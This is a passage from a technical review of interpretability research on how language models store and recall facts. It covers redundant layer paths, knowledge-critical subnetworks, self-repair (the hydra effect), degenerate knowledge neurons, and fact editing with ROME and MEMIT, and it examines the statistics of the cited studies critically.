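Two computations can also pass through the same layer but use different neurons in it. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) measures the overlap between circuits for different tasks as the share of their combined components that they have in common. With one search method, the overlap in Gemma-2 models was between 62 and 100 per cent. When the researchers counted individual neurons instead, it was at most 19 per cent in any model, except between two closely related tasks. A list of layers is therefore too coarse to show whether two paths share a store.

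It's also unclear whether the model uses the deeper paths when nobody intervenes. Hochman and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that the paths might be left over from training. Their lock results show that the model doesn't need to process the name further after the primary path to get the right answer, but further processing might still increase the answer's logit margin. Comparing the margin with and without the lock would test this.

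The location of the alternative paths also depends on what fills the skipped layers. When Hochman and colleagues replaced Gates's activations with a copy of Merkel's most recent representation, path lengths hardly changed, but the alternative paths ended later, on average at layer 17.73 instead of 13.93 in LLaMA and at 20.87 instead of 18.06 in Qwen3. Layers 27 to 30 each appeared in 9–15 per cent of LLaMA's alternative paths, up from 1–3 per cent. Their explanation is that the information about Gates had forced the model to work out the answer earlier in order to override it. The place where a fact is stored should not change with the filler, so these layers are better described as able to work out the answer than as where the fact is stored. The search limit ensured that the primary paths ended at nearly the same depth as before.

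Hochman and colleagues describe their results as a lower bound on redundancy, because a greedy search with only two depth limits will miss many paths. The results are a lower bound on the number of paths, but not necessarily on the number of separate stores of a fact. Suppose 15 layers contribute equally to a fact, and any nine of them are enough to recall it, but eight are not. There are then 5,005 different nine-layer paths, none of which works with a layer removed. Any two of these paths share at least three layers, so a better search could find more paths without finding a second, separate store.

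A direct test would repeat the search with every layer of the primary path excluded, then remove the layers of both paths together. Hochman and colleagues don't report such a test. Their results may explain why the best layer for editing a fact is often not the one where researchers locate it. An edit may work at any stage that recall has to pass through.

### Several sets of weights that damage the same facts

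Searches over individual weights, a much finer unit than layers, can also return several answers. Bayazit, Foroutan and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Knowledge-Critical Subnetworks in Pretrained Language Models*, trained masks that switch off weights in the upper half of GPT-2 models. The training rewarded masks for making the model bad at a target group of 11 to 40 statements, such as "A cafe is a restaurant", for preserving its performance on other statements and ordinary text, and for removing few weights. The researchers call the removed weights a knowledge-critical subnetwork.

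In GPT-2 small, removing a chosen set of about 1.4 per cent of the eligible weights raised the average perplexity on statements from WordNet, a database of word meanings, from 162 to 753. Removing the same number of random weights raised it only to 187, and removing the chosen weights hardly affected other statements. But GPT-2 small predicted many of these facts poorly even before any weights were removed. A perplexity of 162 means that it typically gave the right word a probability of about 0.6 per cent, and on average the word ranked about 45th among its predictions.

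Bayazit and colleagues found different subnetworks when they started their searches from different random seeds. Three subnetworks for the same statements shared only 3 to 4 per cent of their combined weights. The overlap was still much greater than chance. About 0.5 per cent of all eligible weights appeared in at least two of the three subnetworks, compared with about 0.04 per cent expected for three evenly spread random subnetworks of the same size. Some of this overlap may arise because the subnetworks concentrate in the same attention heads.

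Removing any one of these three subnetworks did serious harm. If they backed each other up, removing one would have done little harm, because the other two would still have supplied the facts. The result suggests that the facts are stored across many weights, and that removing any of several different sets of those weights can disrupt them.

Removing all three subnetworks together raised perplexity by 1,984, compared with 379 for removing one. Bayazit and colleagues describe this as amplifying the effect, but perplexity is an exponential function of the loss, so increases in loss that add together multiply the perplexity. For the three groups of statements in this experiment, perplexity started at about 168. Removing one subnetwork multiplied it by about 3.3, so three equal and additive removals would multiply it by about 34, but the actual factor was about 13. This is only a rough calculation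 from averages, but it shows no sign of the extra damage one would expect from losing the last of several backups. The joint removal also harmed other statements, raising their perplexity by 45, compared with less than 1 for a single removal.

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* reports a similar case with neurons. It uses two-step questions, such as a riddle about *The Lion King* that should lead from Simba to Scar. The experiment replaces the activations of up to 12 neurons with those from a simpler question, who the main character is, and checks whether the model then prefers "Simba". In 28 questions, replacing all 12 neurons could change the preferred answer. In 17 of these, either of two groups with no neurons in common could change it alone. These groups are alternative ways of changing the answer, whereas separate stores of the fact would be alternative ways of producing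 it.

Bayazit and colleagues also ran the opposite search, for weights that are sufficient to express the target statements. They found such a subnetwork with only 0.2 per cent of the eligible weights, but removing it harmed other statements as well. They warn that weights may be able to compute a fact without being responsible for it in the full model. The same caution applies to the deeper paths in LLaMA and Qwen3, because a search can combine parts of a model into a working path that the full model never uses.

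### Many circuits and few stores

The number of working circuits can far exceed the number of stores, which is easiest to see in a network small enough to search completely. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute the exclusive-or of two bits. They tested every possible circuit by removing the rest of the network, and found 85 that reproduced the function perfectly.

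At most three of the 85 circuits could be separate mechanisms with no connections in common. The network has only 18 connections, and every working circuit needs at least one of the three that lead to the output. Many of the 85 may differ only in whether they include a connection that doesn't affect the output.

Each circuit also had many possible interpretations. Méloux and colleagues assigned logic gates such as AND and OR to the neurons and found that an average of about 536 assignments per circuit matched the activations. As the hidden layers went from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. The number fell when one network had to learn several logic gates at once, at least up to four. This fits the idea that spare capacity produces alternatives, and a language model has far more to store than these networks do. But a somewhat larger network that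 distinguished handwritten zeros from ones still had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

Finding one circuit that is sufficient to produce a fact doesn't show that it is the only one, so two research groups can report different circuits for the same fact and both be correct. But two circuits are interchangeable stores only if each still works after the other is removed, and a small overlap between them doesn't show this.

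*All Circuits Lead to Rome* describes two circuits in GPT-2 that supply the missing name in a sentence about two people. Each was 100 per cent accurate with the rest of the model's connections switched off. One had 1,158 connections and the other 1,289, and they shared only 96. Yet when the researchers removed the first circuit and left everything else in place, accuracy fell to 46 per cent, about the same as guessing between the two names, even though some 93 per cent of the second circuit's connections were intact. Either the 96 shared connections were essential or the rest of the model interfered with what remained of the second circuit. In both cases, the second circuit was sufficient in isolation but couldn't take over when the model lost the first.

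*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tests whether circuits that look different also do different things. The researchers extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a task that involves copying an earlier word in a sequence. They varied how common the words were and repeated each search three times. The circuits differed even between repeats, but connections found with rare words also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most word-frequency groups recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. The circuits differed mainly because the search selected among connections that could replace one another.

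The same paper includes a check that could be adapted for research on facts. The researchers trained small transformers to use a cue to choose between two rules, copying an answer from the prompt or recalling it from memory. In six of these models, suppression confirmed that the rules relied on different components, and the circuit search then detected the difference. Researchers could similarly train a small model to store the same fact in two known sets of layers, then test whether lock and isolate recover both.

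## What redundancy does for recall when neurons are removed or questions garbled

A language model may still recall a fact after someone switches off part of the network, or when the question contains errors. Storing the fact a second time doesn't automatically improve both kinds of robustness. A second store for Tanzania's capital would help if the first were damaged. It would help with the misspelled prompt "The captial of Tanzania is" only if the misspelling disabled the first store but not the second.

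### Self-repair after damage

Some parts of a model start to work only after others have failed. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang et al., 2022) describes backup heads that take over in GPT-2 small's name task when an experimenter knocks out the heads that normally copy the name.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, looked for the same behaviour in factual recall. They tested a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family on 1,209 CounterFact prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". For each prompt, they replaced one layer's attention or feed-forward output at the last word with its output on other prompts, and tracked the logit of the model's top answer.

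A layer's direct effect is what its own output adds to the answer's logit. Its total effect is how far the logit falls when researchers replace that output and let all the later layers respond. For most prompts and layers tested, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. It should have been at least as large, since the damage can also disrupt later layers, so something after the damaged layer was making up part of the loss.

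To measure this, McGrath and colleagues add up the changes in the direct effects of all the later parts. If they replace the attention output of layer $k$ in a model with $L$ layers, the compensatory effect is

$$\mathrm{CE} = \sum_{l=k+1}^{L} \Delta \mathrm{DE}(a^l) + \sum_{l=k}^{L} \Delta \mathrm{DE}(m^l)$$

Here $a^l$ and $m^l$ are the attention and feed-forward outputs of layer $l$, and $\Delta\mathrm{DE}$ is the change in a part's direct effect. The second sum starts at $k$ because the feed-forward part of a layer runs after its attention. The following numbers, which are invented, show how it works for the answer "baseball":

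| Part | Adds to the logit normally | Adds with attention layer 18 removed | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Attention layer 18 | 2.0 | 0 | −2.0 |
| Attention layer 20 | 0.5 | 1.2 | +0.7 |
| Late feed-forward layers | −1.5 | −0.8 | +0.7 |
| Everything else | 9.0 | 9.0 | 0 |
| Total | 10.0 | 9.4 | −0.6 |

Layer 18 has a direct effect of 2.0 but a total effect of only 0.6. The difference of 1.4 is the compensatory effect, so later parts of the model restore 70 per cent of the loss.

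McGrath and colleagues found roughly the same share at the middle layers of the real model, where compensation was strongest. In their example prompts, attention layer 20 contributed substantially more after they removed an earlier attention layer. They named this the hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when it lost one. They measured logits, so softmax can't have produced the effect, and two neurons whose contributions simply add would have a compensatory effect of zero.

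### Compensation without a backup

The late feed-forward layers tend to lower the logit of the model's top answer, which McGrath and colleagues call erasure. When attention promotes that answer less strongly, these layers lower it less, so some of this compensation happens without another part taking over. Reduced erasure made up more of the compensation when the damaged attention layer was deeper, and almost all of it at layer 23 of 32. Compensation was also most regular at layer 23, where a linear fit to the direct effects accounted for 92 per cent of the variation between prompts.

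Damage can look mild when late layers erase less in response, even if the model has no second store of the fact. Suppose the late layers always cancel 40 per cent of what the earlier layers add to the answer's logit. If the earlier layers add 10, the final logit is 6. Removing a layer that adds 2 lowers it to 4.8, a loss of 1.2 instead of 2, so the measured compensation is 40 per cent. But removing all the earlier layers' contributions lowers the logit to 0, because the late layers only cancel part of those contributions and don't store the answer themselves.

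The last normalisation step can soften the damage too. Before calculating the logits, Chinchilla divides the final vector $z$ by its typical size:

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(z) = \frac{z}{\sigma(z)}\,G, \qquad \sigma(z) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} z_i^2}$$

where $d$ is the length of the vector's list of numbers and $G$ is a fixed scaling learned in training. If removing a layer makes the final vector shorter, the model divides by a smaller number and everything that remains counts for more. In the example above, a 3 per cent fall in $\sigma$ would raise the damaged logit from 9.4 to about 9.7 and halve the loss, although no part has changed its output. But this step multiplies every answer's logit by the same factor, so it can't put "baseball" back in first place once a rival has overtaken it. (Older models such as GPT-2 also add a constant vector here, so for them this is only approximately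 true.)

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) identifies this rescaling as one mechanism of self-repair. The other is anti-erasure, in which a small set of neurons erases less than before. McGrath and colleagues held the normalisation factor fixed when calculating direct effects so that the contributions would add up. Their figure of 70 per cent therefore doesn't show how much rescaling contributes.

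Rushing and Nanda removed single attention heads in models of several families and sizes, and found self-repair in all of them. The repair was incomplete and noisy, but on some prompts it more than made up for the loss. An average of 70 per cent is therefore a poor guide to what will happen to any particular fact.

### A second store at work, or a reaction to the loss

If a model has two working stores of a fact, both contribute all the time, and removing one leaves the other's contribution unchanged. In self-repair, a later part of the model contributes more after the removal than before. An experimenter can tell these cases apart by recording each part's contribution with and without the removal.

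A second test suppresses group A while freezing all later parts at the outputs saved from a normal run. If the model still gives the answer only when the later parts are free to change, it depends on their reaction to the suppression. If it still gives the answer with them frozen, the result is harder to interpret, because the saved outputs include whatever those parts had computed from A.

The order of the layers also matters here, because only later parts of the model can respond to a removal. Suppose group A is in earlier layers than group B, and B is normally inactive. Removing B has no effect, and removing A activates B, so the model fails only when both are off, just as in the Dodoma puzzle. To rule this out, one would have to check whether B contributes anything when nothing is suppressed.

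In their 2024 preprint, Chen and colleagues found that suppressing some neurons slightly raised the probability of the right answer, and they suggested that other groups of neurons were compensating. Rushing and Nanda found that models sometimes overcorrect, so this is possible. But the suppressed neurons may instead have been lowering that probability, and the preprint doesn't report what the other groups contributed before and after the suppression.

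Even a genuine reaction to a removal doesn't show that the reacting part stores the fact. McGrath and colleagues changed outputs only at the last word of the prompt, so whatever the early layers had gathered about Honus Wagner at his name was still there. Attention layer 20 may have read "baseball" from the same place as the layer it compensated for. Blocking both layers' access to the name would test this. McGrath and colleagues also note that it is uncertain whether layer 20 replaces only the lost contribution to the logit or also other information that the removed layer would have passed on.

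### Why a model would repair itself

Models never lose a layer in normal use, so it's odd that they can compensate for losing one. Wang and colleagues suspected that the cause in GPT-2 was dropout, a technique used in its training that sets randomly chosen activations to zero so that the network doesn't rely too heavily on any one of them. Dropout may encourage backup heads in GPT-2, but it isn't necessary for self-repair, because DeepMind trained Chinchilla without dropout or any similar technique and that model also repairs itself.

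McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training might occasionally break a component by accident, and that a model able to cope with such breakages would do better during training. Rushing and Nanda point to evidence for the iterative inference hypothesis, which holds that each layer slightly improves the current prediction. If so, later layers would partly compensate for almost any loss, and the model would need no dedicated backups.

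In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that neighbouring layers partly cancel each other's contributions even in undamaged models. They compared what each layer adds to the residual stream over about 100,000 tokens of text. In five of seven model families (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), the contributions of neighbouring layers pointed in partly opposite directions, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. If the two contributions are equally long, the second layer cancels about a fifth of what the first one added.

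The behaviour is learned. In OLMo 7B, it was absent 5 per cent of the way through training and had begun to appear by 21 per cent. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models don't show it, and Patrawala and colleagues suggest that dropout may be the reason. If so, dropout hinders this form of correction, though it may affect backup heads differently.

Patrawala and colleagues tested whether a layer responds to the one before it by scaling the earlier layer's contribution up and down. When they doubled the contribution, the next layer opposed it more strongly. When they deleted it, the next layer often wrote partly in the direction of the missing contribution, which looks like self-repair in fairly modern models. They are cautious about this result because deletion puts the model in a state it never normally enters, and the response may be unrelated to the layer's ordinary corrections.

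The corrections are also selective, so a neuron that can be suppressed harmlessly does not necessarily have a backup. If a layer writes an amount $\Delta$ in some direction and the next layer responds with $\lambda\Delta$, then $(1+\lambda)\Delta$ remains. For the strongest components of a layer's output, the values of $\lambda$ clustered around −1 and 0.5. When $\lambda$ is −1, the next layer removes the whole contribution, so suppressing a neuron that writes only in this direction would change almost nothing. By the measure of McGrath and colleagues, later layers would have fully compensated for the loss, even though there is no backup and the neuron had no lasting influence. When $\lambda$ is 0.5, suppressing the neuron would remove one and a half times what it wrote.

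Patrawala and colleagues studied general text and measured vectors rather than answers, so it's unclear how much these corrections help a model recall facts after damage.

### Errors in the question

Chen and colleagues tested robustness to garbled questions in their 2025 paper. They trained GPT-2 and LLaMA2-7b further so that the models knew the answers to TempLAMA questions about 2018. They then garbled each question by replacing one item with a special marker, inserting a marker, or deleting an item. These changes only roughly imitate real typing errors, since a marker that says "replace" is not much like a spelling mistake.

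They then switched off all of a fact's degenerate knowledge neurons (DKNs) by setting either their activations or their connection weights to zero. In the damaged model, they compared the probability of the right answer for the clean question $Q$ with its probability for the garbled question $Q^*$:

$$\Delta\mathrm{Prob} = \frac{P(Q) - P(Q^*)}{P(Q)}$$

In an intact model, garbling the question lowered the probability only slightly. With the DKNs off, garbling lowered it by roughly 30 to 50 per cent, more than with the fact's other knowledge neurons off and much more than with random neurons off. The gap between DKNs and other knowledge neurons was moderate in three of the four settings (Cohen's $d$ of about 0.5) and large in the fourth (1.11).

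Chen and colleagues conclude that suppressing DKNs undermines robustness to errors. But the same result would follow from switching off any neurons that contribute a lot to the answer. Suppose there are two possible answers, garbling always takes 2 off the logit margin, and the suppressed neurons had been adding 4:

| Model | Margin, clean | Margin, garbled | Probability, clean | Probability, garbled | Fall |
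|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Intact | 6 | 4 | 0.998 | 0.982 | 1.6% |
| Neurons off | 2 | 0 | 0.881 | 0.500 | 43% |

Garbling reduces the margin by the same amount in both rows. The effect looks far worse in the second row because the margin there is already smaller. This could happen even if these neurons play no part in handling errors and don't come in interchangeable groups. The extra training makes this explanation more plausible, since it probably gave the facts large margins to begin with.

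An appendix reports a simpler measure, accuracy on garbled questions that the intact model answered correctly. Suppressing the DKNs appears to have lowered it by no more than about 10 percentage points. That was again more damage than suppressing the comparison neurons did, but the models still answered most of the questions correctly. Either the rest of the network also holds these facts, or the DKNs were mostly raising the model's confidence in answers it would have given anyway.

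In the opposite experiment, Chen and colleagues doubled the DKNs' activations or weights on garbled questions that the models had got wrong. This corrected about twice as many answers as doubling the other knowledge neurons did. The gains seem to have been at most about 20 percentage points, so most of the wrong answers remained wrong.

The way the neurons are selected explains much of the gains. AMIG selects neurons that raise the probability of the right answer, so amplifying them should help regardless of what caused the mistake. The clustering method then keeps only groups that pass its probability filter, leaving the rest as the "other" knowledge neurons. DKNs would therefore outperform those neurons even if the number of groups made no difference.

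The samples in this experiment were also small, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. For two equal samples of size $n$, $t = d\sqrt{n/2}$, where $t$ is the test statistic and $d$ is the effect size. The published values therefore imply about 560 questions for GPT-2 but only about 87 for LLaMA2. The paper also reports one GPT-2 effect size inconsistently, as 1.73 in the appendix text and 1.31 in the table.

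### Many groups against few

These experiments show that DKNs matter for the answer. Showing that having several groups makes a model robust would require comparing facts with many interchangeable groups to facts with few. Chen and colleagues, whose method found between two and eight groups per fact, could have garbled the questions in the intact models and checked whether the models still answered correctly more often for facts with more groups. The facts would need similar margins on the clean question, since a fact the model has learned well may have both more groups and a larger margin.

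A more controlled test would use a single fact stored in three groups of neurons. Researchers could switch off two of the groups in one run, then keep all three in another but turn them down until the clean question has the same margin as in the first run. If the number of groups matters in itself, garbling the question should harm recall more in the first run. Chen and colleagues always suppressed or amplified all the groups together, so their results can't show what the second or third group adds.

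Having several groups of neurons could help with garbled questions if the groups depend on different words. If one group depends mainly on the word "capital" and another mainly on "Tanzania", a misspelling of "capital" might deactivate the first but not the second. But if both groups use the same representation of Tanzania, misspelling the name could disable both. Recording which groups stay active on garbled questions would show which of these happens.

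A model may not need several groups of neurons to cope with misspellings. A single neuron that recognises many spellings of a name, like the one Yona and colleagues found for Barack Obama, makes a model robust to errors in the question but not to that neuron being switched off.

### Using the neurons to check facts

Chen and colleagues' other evidence that DKNs make recall more reliable comes from fact-checking. In the 2023 paper, they paired questions with either the true answer or a random answer of the same type, such as Dar es Salaam for Tanzania's capital. For each relation, they used one part of the questions to find DKNs and kept those that recurred often. They then gave the model statements from the other part and called a statement true if these neurons had a high enough average score. For comparison, they asked the model directly whether each statement was true.

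The results are F1 scores, which combine two measures. Precision $P$ is the share of statements judged true that really are true, and recall $R$ is the share of true statements judged true:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

| Questions | Model | Asking the model | Using DKNs | Reported gain |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| English | BERT | 0.460 | 0.535 | 16% |
| English | m-BERT | 0.362 | 0.541 | 49% |
| English | GPT-2 | 0.021 | 0.415 | 1,876% |
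| English | m-GPT | 0.021 | 0.433 | 1,962% |
| Chinese | m-BERT | 0.020 | 0.654 | 3,170% |
| Chinese | m-GPT | 0.0004 | 0.669 | 167,150% |

The largest percentage gains come from dividing by comparison scores close to zero. Where the comparison score was reasonably high, the gain was 16 or 49 per cent.

The near-zero scores are hard to believe. When asked directly in Chinese, m-GPT had a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.0002. A model with full recall has the lowest possible precision when it labels every statement true, and that precision equals the share of statements that are actually true. So at most one statement in 5,000 can have been true, which doesn't fit how Chen and colleagues describe building the test.

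If half the statements were true, as their description suggests, calling everything true would give a precision of 0.5 and an F1 score of 0.667. Only one of the six F1 scores for DKNs is higher, by 0.002. On the English questions, precision was about 0.5 for the two BERT models and 0.31 for the other two, so under this assumption the neurons did no better than guessing. The Chinese results look stronger, with precisions of 0.87 and 0.97. The paper doesn't report the share of true statements, which is needed to interpret all of these scores.

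The 2023 test also lacks a comparison with ordinary knowledge neurons. The 2024 preprint makes that comparison using TempLAMA, and includes an easier version in which the neurons come from the tested question and its true answer. The last two columns show the accuracy that the published precision and recall would imply if half the statements were true; the preprint doesn't report these figures.

| Model | Source of the neurons | F1, knowledge neurons | F1, DKNs | Accuracy, knowledge neurons | Accuracy, DKNs |
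|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-2 | Other questions | 0.500 | 0.508 | 49% | 50% |
| LLaMA2-7b | Other questions | 0.468 | 0.502 | 48% | 50% |
| GPT-2 | Same question | 0.618 | 0.667 | 61% | 58% |
| LLaMA2-7b | Same question | 0.643 | 0.682 | 59% | 55% |

In the realistic version, where the neurons come from other questions, DKNs beat ordinary knowledge neurons by 0.008 on GPT-2, and both perform at about chance. In the easier version, DKNs have higher F1 scores because they label more statements as true, but they would be less accurate. In LLaMA2, they label 95.5 per cent of the true statements as true, but only 53 per cent of the statements they label as true actually are. The easier version also has little practical use, because the checker already has the true answer.

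Asking the models directly again gave scores near zero, 0.015 for GPT-2 and 0.036 for LLaMA2, probably because the models didn't reply in a usable form. GPT-2's precision and recall were both 0.015. On a balanced test, this would mean that it was wrong 98.5 per cent of the time, so reversing its verdicts would make it right 98.5 per cent of the time. Chen and colleagues left GPT-2 out of a related test with longer texts because it only echoed the prompt.

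### Degeneracy and model size

The preprint also claims that degeneracy increases with a model's complexity, which it equates with the number of parameters. The evidence is a comparison of two models, GPT-2 and LLaMA2-7b, which also differ in design, training data and amount of training. With only two models, any difference in both size and degeneracy produces a perfect correlation, positive or negative.

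Chen and colleagues assumed that if one model does better than another on tasks that use degenerate knowledge neurons (DKNs), it has more degeneracy. They didn't compare degeneracy directly. They observed that LLaMA2 reacted more strongly than GPT-2 to changes in its DKNs, learned new facts better and checked facts better. But we would expect a larger, newer model to learn better with or without DKNs. The fact-checking results don't consistently support the claim, since GPT-2 scored slightly higher (0.508 against 0.502) when the neurons came from other questions.

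The Generalized Curvature Ratio, the researchers' own measure of degeneracy, averaged more than twice as high for GPT-2 as for LLaMA2 in the 2025 paper, which is evidence against the claim that LLaMA2's facts are more degenerate. The clustering method supports the claim, because it found facts with eight groups in LLaMA2 and no such facts in GPT-2. But LLaMA2 has far more neurons and layers in which to find groups, so this could happen even if its facts were no more degenerate.

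The published 2025 paper leaves out both the fact-checking tests and the claim about size. A better test of that claim would use a model family such as Pythia, which has many sizes trained on the same data. Researchers could count the interchangeable groups of neurons for facts that all the models recall equally well, and compare each count with the number found among randomly chosen neurons in the same model.

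## Editing a fact that has more than one store

Model editing changes a model's weights so that it gives a new answer for a chosen fact, while leaving other facts alone. It can be used to correct an error or to update the name of a president after an election. The best-known editing methods change a single layer or a few neighbouring ones, and the model usually gives the new answer afterwards. This is surprising if the model has several stores of the fact, because the unchanged stores should still supply the old answer. Either the fact had only one store and the edit reached it, or an edit can succeed without changing every store.

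### How ROME and MEMIT write a new answer

Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced ROME in 2022 and MEMIT later that year. Both methods apply the key-value description to a whole feed-forward layer at once. The key is the list of the layer's neuron activations at the last token of the subject's name, and the value is the vector that the layer then adds to the residual stream. To change Tanzania's capital to Arusha, ROME works roughly as follows:

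1. Run the model on text about Tanzania and record the activations $u$ of one layer's neurons at the name.
2. Search for a vector $m^*$ that makes the model answer "Arusha" when it replaces the layer's output at that position.
3. Change the layer's output weights so that the activations $u$ now produce $m^*$.

Let $W$ be the matrix whose columns are the neurons' output vectors. The layer's normal output is $Wu$, and the new weights are

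$$W' = W + \frac{(m^* - Wu)\,(C^{-1}u)^\top}{u^\top C^{-1} u}$$

The matrix $C$ describes how the neurons' activations vary together in ordinary text. Multiplying $W'$ by $u$ gives exactly $m^*$. For activations that have little in common with $u$, the added term is small, so the model's answers about Kenya should stay the same. MEMIT can change many facts at once. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) note in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* that when MEMIT edits a single fact, it differs from ROME only in spreading the change over several layers.

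The edit replaces what one layer adds at the subject's name, but the weights of all the other layers stay as they were. Suppose three layers each add 3 to Dodoma's logit, and Arusha starts with a logit of 2. An edit to one of these layers removes its 3 from Dodoma and adds 12 to Arusha:

| State of the model | Dodoma | Arusha | Probability of Dodoma |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Before the edit | 9 | 2 | 0.999 |
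| After the edit | 6 | 14 | 0.0003 |
| After the edit, with three quarters of the added 12 removed | 6 | 5 | 0.73 |

The edit leaves two of the three contributions to Dodoma intact, even though it looks like a complete success. Once something weakens the new signal, the model answers Dodoma again. If the edit had also removed those two contributions, Dodoma's logit would be 0, and weakening the new signal by the same amount would leave Arusha ahead by 5. Someone who checks only the edited model's answer can't tell whether the old contributions are still there. This matters for deleting a fact, though it may not for updating one.

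### Where researchers locate a fact and where an edit works

Meng and colleagues chose which layers to edit with causal tracing, a test of where in a model the information about a fact passes through. It adds random noise to the subject's name so that the model loses the answer, then restores the saved outputs of a few layers from a normal run. The tracing effect is the share of the lost probability that comes back:

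$$T = \frac{P_{\text{restored}} - P_{\text{noised}}}{P_{\text{normal}} - P_{\text{noised}}}$$

For "The Space Needle is in the city of", noise lowered the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. If restoring some layers raised it to 0.462, the tracing effect would be 0.5.

On average, tracing pointed to early feed-forward layers, and ROME by default edits layer 6 of GPT-J, which has 28 layers and 6 billion parameters. But averages can hide differences between facts, so Hase and colleagues traced, one by one, 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J completed correctly. ROME and MEMIT can change facts by editing layers 4 to 9, but many of the facts seemed to be stored elsewhere, for example in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20.

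The researchers then edited the facts at nine different layers and scored each edit by how far it raised the probability of the new answer, as a share of the largest possible rise:

$$\text{Rewrite score} = \frac{P_{\text{after}} - P_{\text{before}}}{1 - P_{\text{before}}}$$

A larger tracing effect at a layer did not generally mean that editing the fact there worked better. The correlation between the two was close to zero at most layers and slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6. The choice of layer to edit accounted for 94.7 per cent of the variation in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8 per cent.

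These figures exaggerate the mismatch somewhat. ROME's average score was 99 per cent at layer 6 and above 96 per cent at every tested layer except the last, layer 28, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. Much of the 94.7 per cent may just reflect the worse results at layer 28.

Hase and colleagues also tested whether tracing predicted the success of edits made with MEMIT and with ordinary fine-tuning of one layer or five. Besides inserting a false answer, they tried to restore the model's answer to the noised prompt, to lower the right answer's probability, to raise it, and to get the right answer despite the noise. On average, the choice of layer explained 58.5 per cent of the variation in editing success, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. The link was strongest when fine-tuning had to produce the right answer despite the noise, which is the task most like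 tracing. The mismatch also appeared in GPT-2 XL, with a second set of questions and with another way of locating facts.

Tracing did give some useful guidance by pointing to the last token of the subject's name, where ROME works better than at other tokens.

### Why a change to one layer can be enough

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override what earlier or later layers contribute. On this view, many layers could store a given fact, and some of them happen to. They find this surprising, since swapping a transformer's layers usually damages it badly.

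An edit can work at a layer that didn't store the fact, because the edited layer doesn't need to do the storing layer's job. ROME searches directly for a vector that makes the model give the new answer, and any layer can write such a vector as long as later parts of the model still read from the subject's name.

The mismatch could arise even if a fact had only one store. Suppose only layer 18 stores Tanzania's capital. Tracing might then point to layer 18, but an edit at layer 6 could add enough support for Arusha to outweigh layer 18's support for Dodoma. The edit could also change layer 18's input so that the layer no longer promotes Dodoma. The results of Hase and colleagues therefore fit redundancy but are not evidence for it.

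Hochman and colleagues searched for the layers that a subject's name must pass through. They propose that an edit succeeds by acting at a necessary stage of processing, which may not be where the model stores the fact, but they did not test this by editing. If this were the whole explanation, edits at layers that recall can skip should fail. ROME succeeded at eight of the nine layers tested in GPT-J, but Hochman and colleagues studied different models, so this result does not directly contradict their proposal. One could test it by finding a fact's path in LLaMA 3.1 and comparing edits at layers on and off that path.

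Another possibility is that tracing doesn't locate stores. A large effect at layer 18 shows that information about the fact is present there, but earlier layers may have supplied it.

The old answer could survive the edit under each of these explanations. One can find out whether it does only by weakening the edit and asking the model the question again.

### One mask that reverses many edits

Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, looked for a small set of weights that all edits depend on. Their mask is a grid of ones and zeros, with one entry for each weight in an edited layer's output matrix. Multiplying the edited weights by the mask sets some of them to zero and leaves the rest at their edited values. They trained a single mask for each combination of model and editing method. If every edit relied on different weights, no such mask could work on edits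 it wasn't trained on.

Training minimised a sum of three terms, which we can write as

$$\mathcal{L} = \beta D + \max(0,\; s - 0.10) + \max(0,\; 3 - m)$$

Here $D$ measures how far the masked model's output probabilities are from those of the model before the edit, and $\beta$ is its weight. The second term penalises a mask that removes more than 10 per cent of the layer's weights, where $s$ is the share removed. The third term penalises a mask until $m$, the logit margin of the original answer over the new one, reaches 3. At that margin the original answer is about 20 times as probable as the new one.

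Holmov and colleagues used GPT-2 XL, LLaMA-3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 7B. For ROME, they trained the mask on 3,000 separate CounterFact edits and tested it on 1,700 others covering the same ten relations. For MEMIT, they made 1,000 edits at once for training and 1,000 different ones for testing. MEMIT changes several layers, but the mask covers only the last of them. The table gives the results on the test edits.

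| Method and model | Weights removed | Prefers original answer to new one | Same top word as before the edit | Perplexity: original, edited, masked |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ROME, GPT-2 XL | 10.0% | 82% | 77% | 17.80, 44.51, 25.68 |
| ROME, LLaMA-3.2 | 10.0% | 79% | 72% | 9.46, 9.59, 10.14 |
| ROME, Qwen2.5 | 15.3% | 68% | 66% | 7.43, 8.07, 7.76 |
| MEMIT, GPT-2 XL | 4.5% | 74% | 78% | 17.80, 17.90, 19.00 |
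| MEMIT, LLaMA-3.2 | 8.8% | 78% | 65% | 9.46, 10.78, 12.53 |
| MEMIT, Qwen2.5 | 7.9% | 70% | 60% | 7.43, 7.66, 7.74 |

Without the mask, the edited models preferred the original answer in at most 7.2 per cent of cases, and usually in fewer than 2 per cent. The mask also repaired much of the general damage that ROME did to GPT-2 XL, though in four of the six rows it raised perplexity slightly.

The 68 per cent figure is modest, because a model that ranked the two answers at random would put the original first half the time. On ten relations that were absent from training, the figure was 77 per cent in GPT-2 XL but only 59 per cent in LLaMA-3.2. A match with the model's top word from before the edit is less likely to happen by chance, but that word wasn't necessarily the correct answer. Before any edit, GPT-2 XL gave the original answers an average probability of only 0.045, which suggests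 that it had learned many of them poorly.

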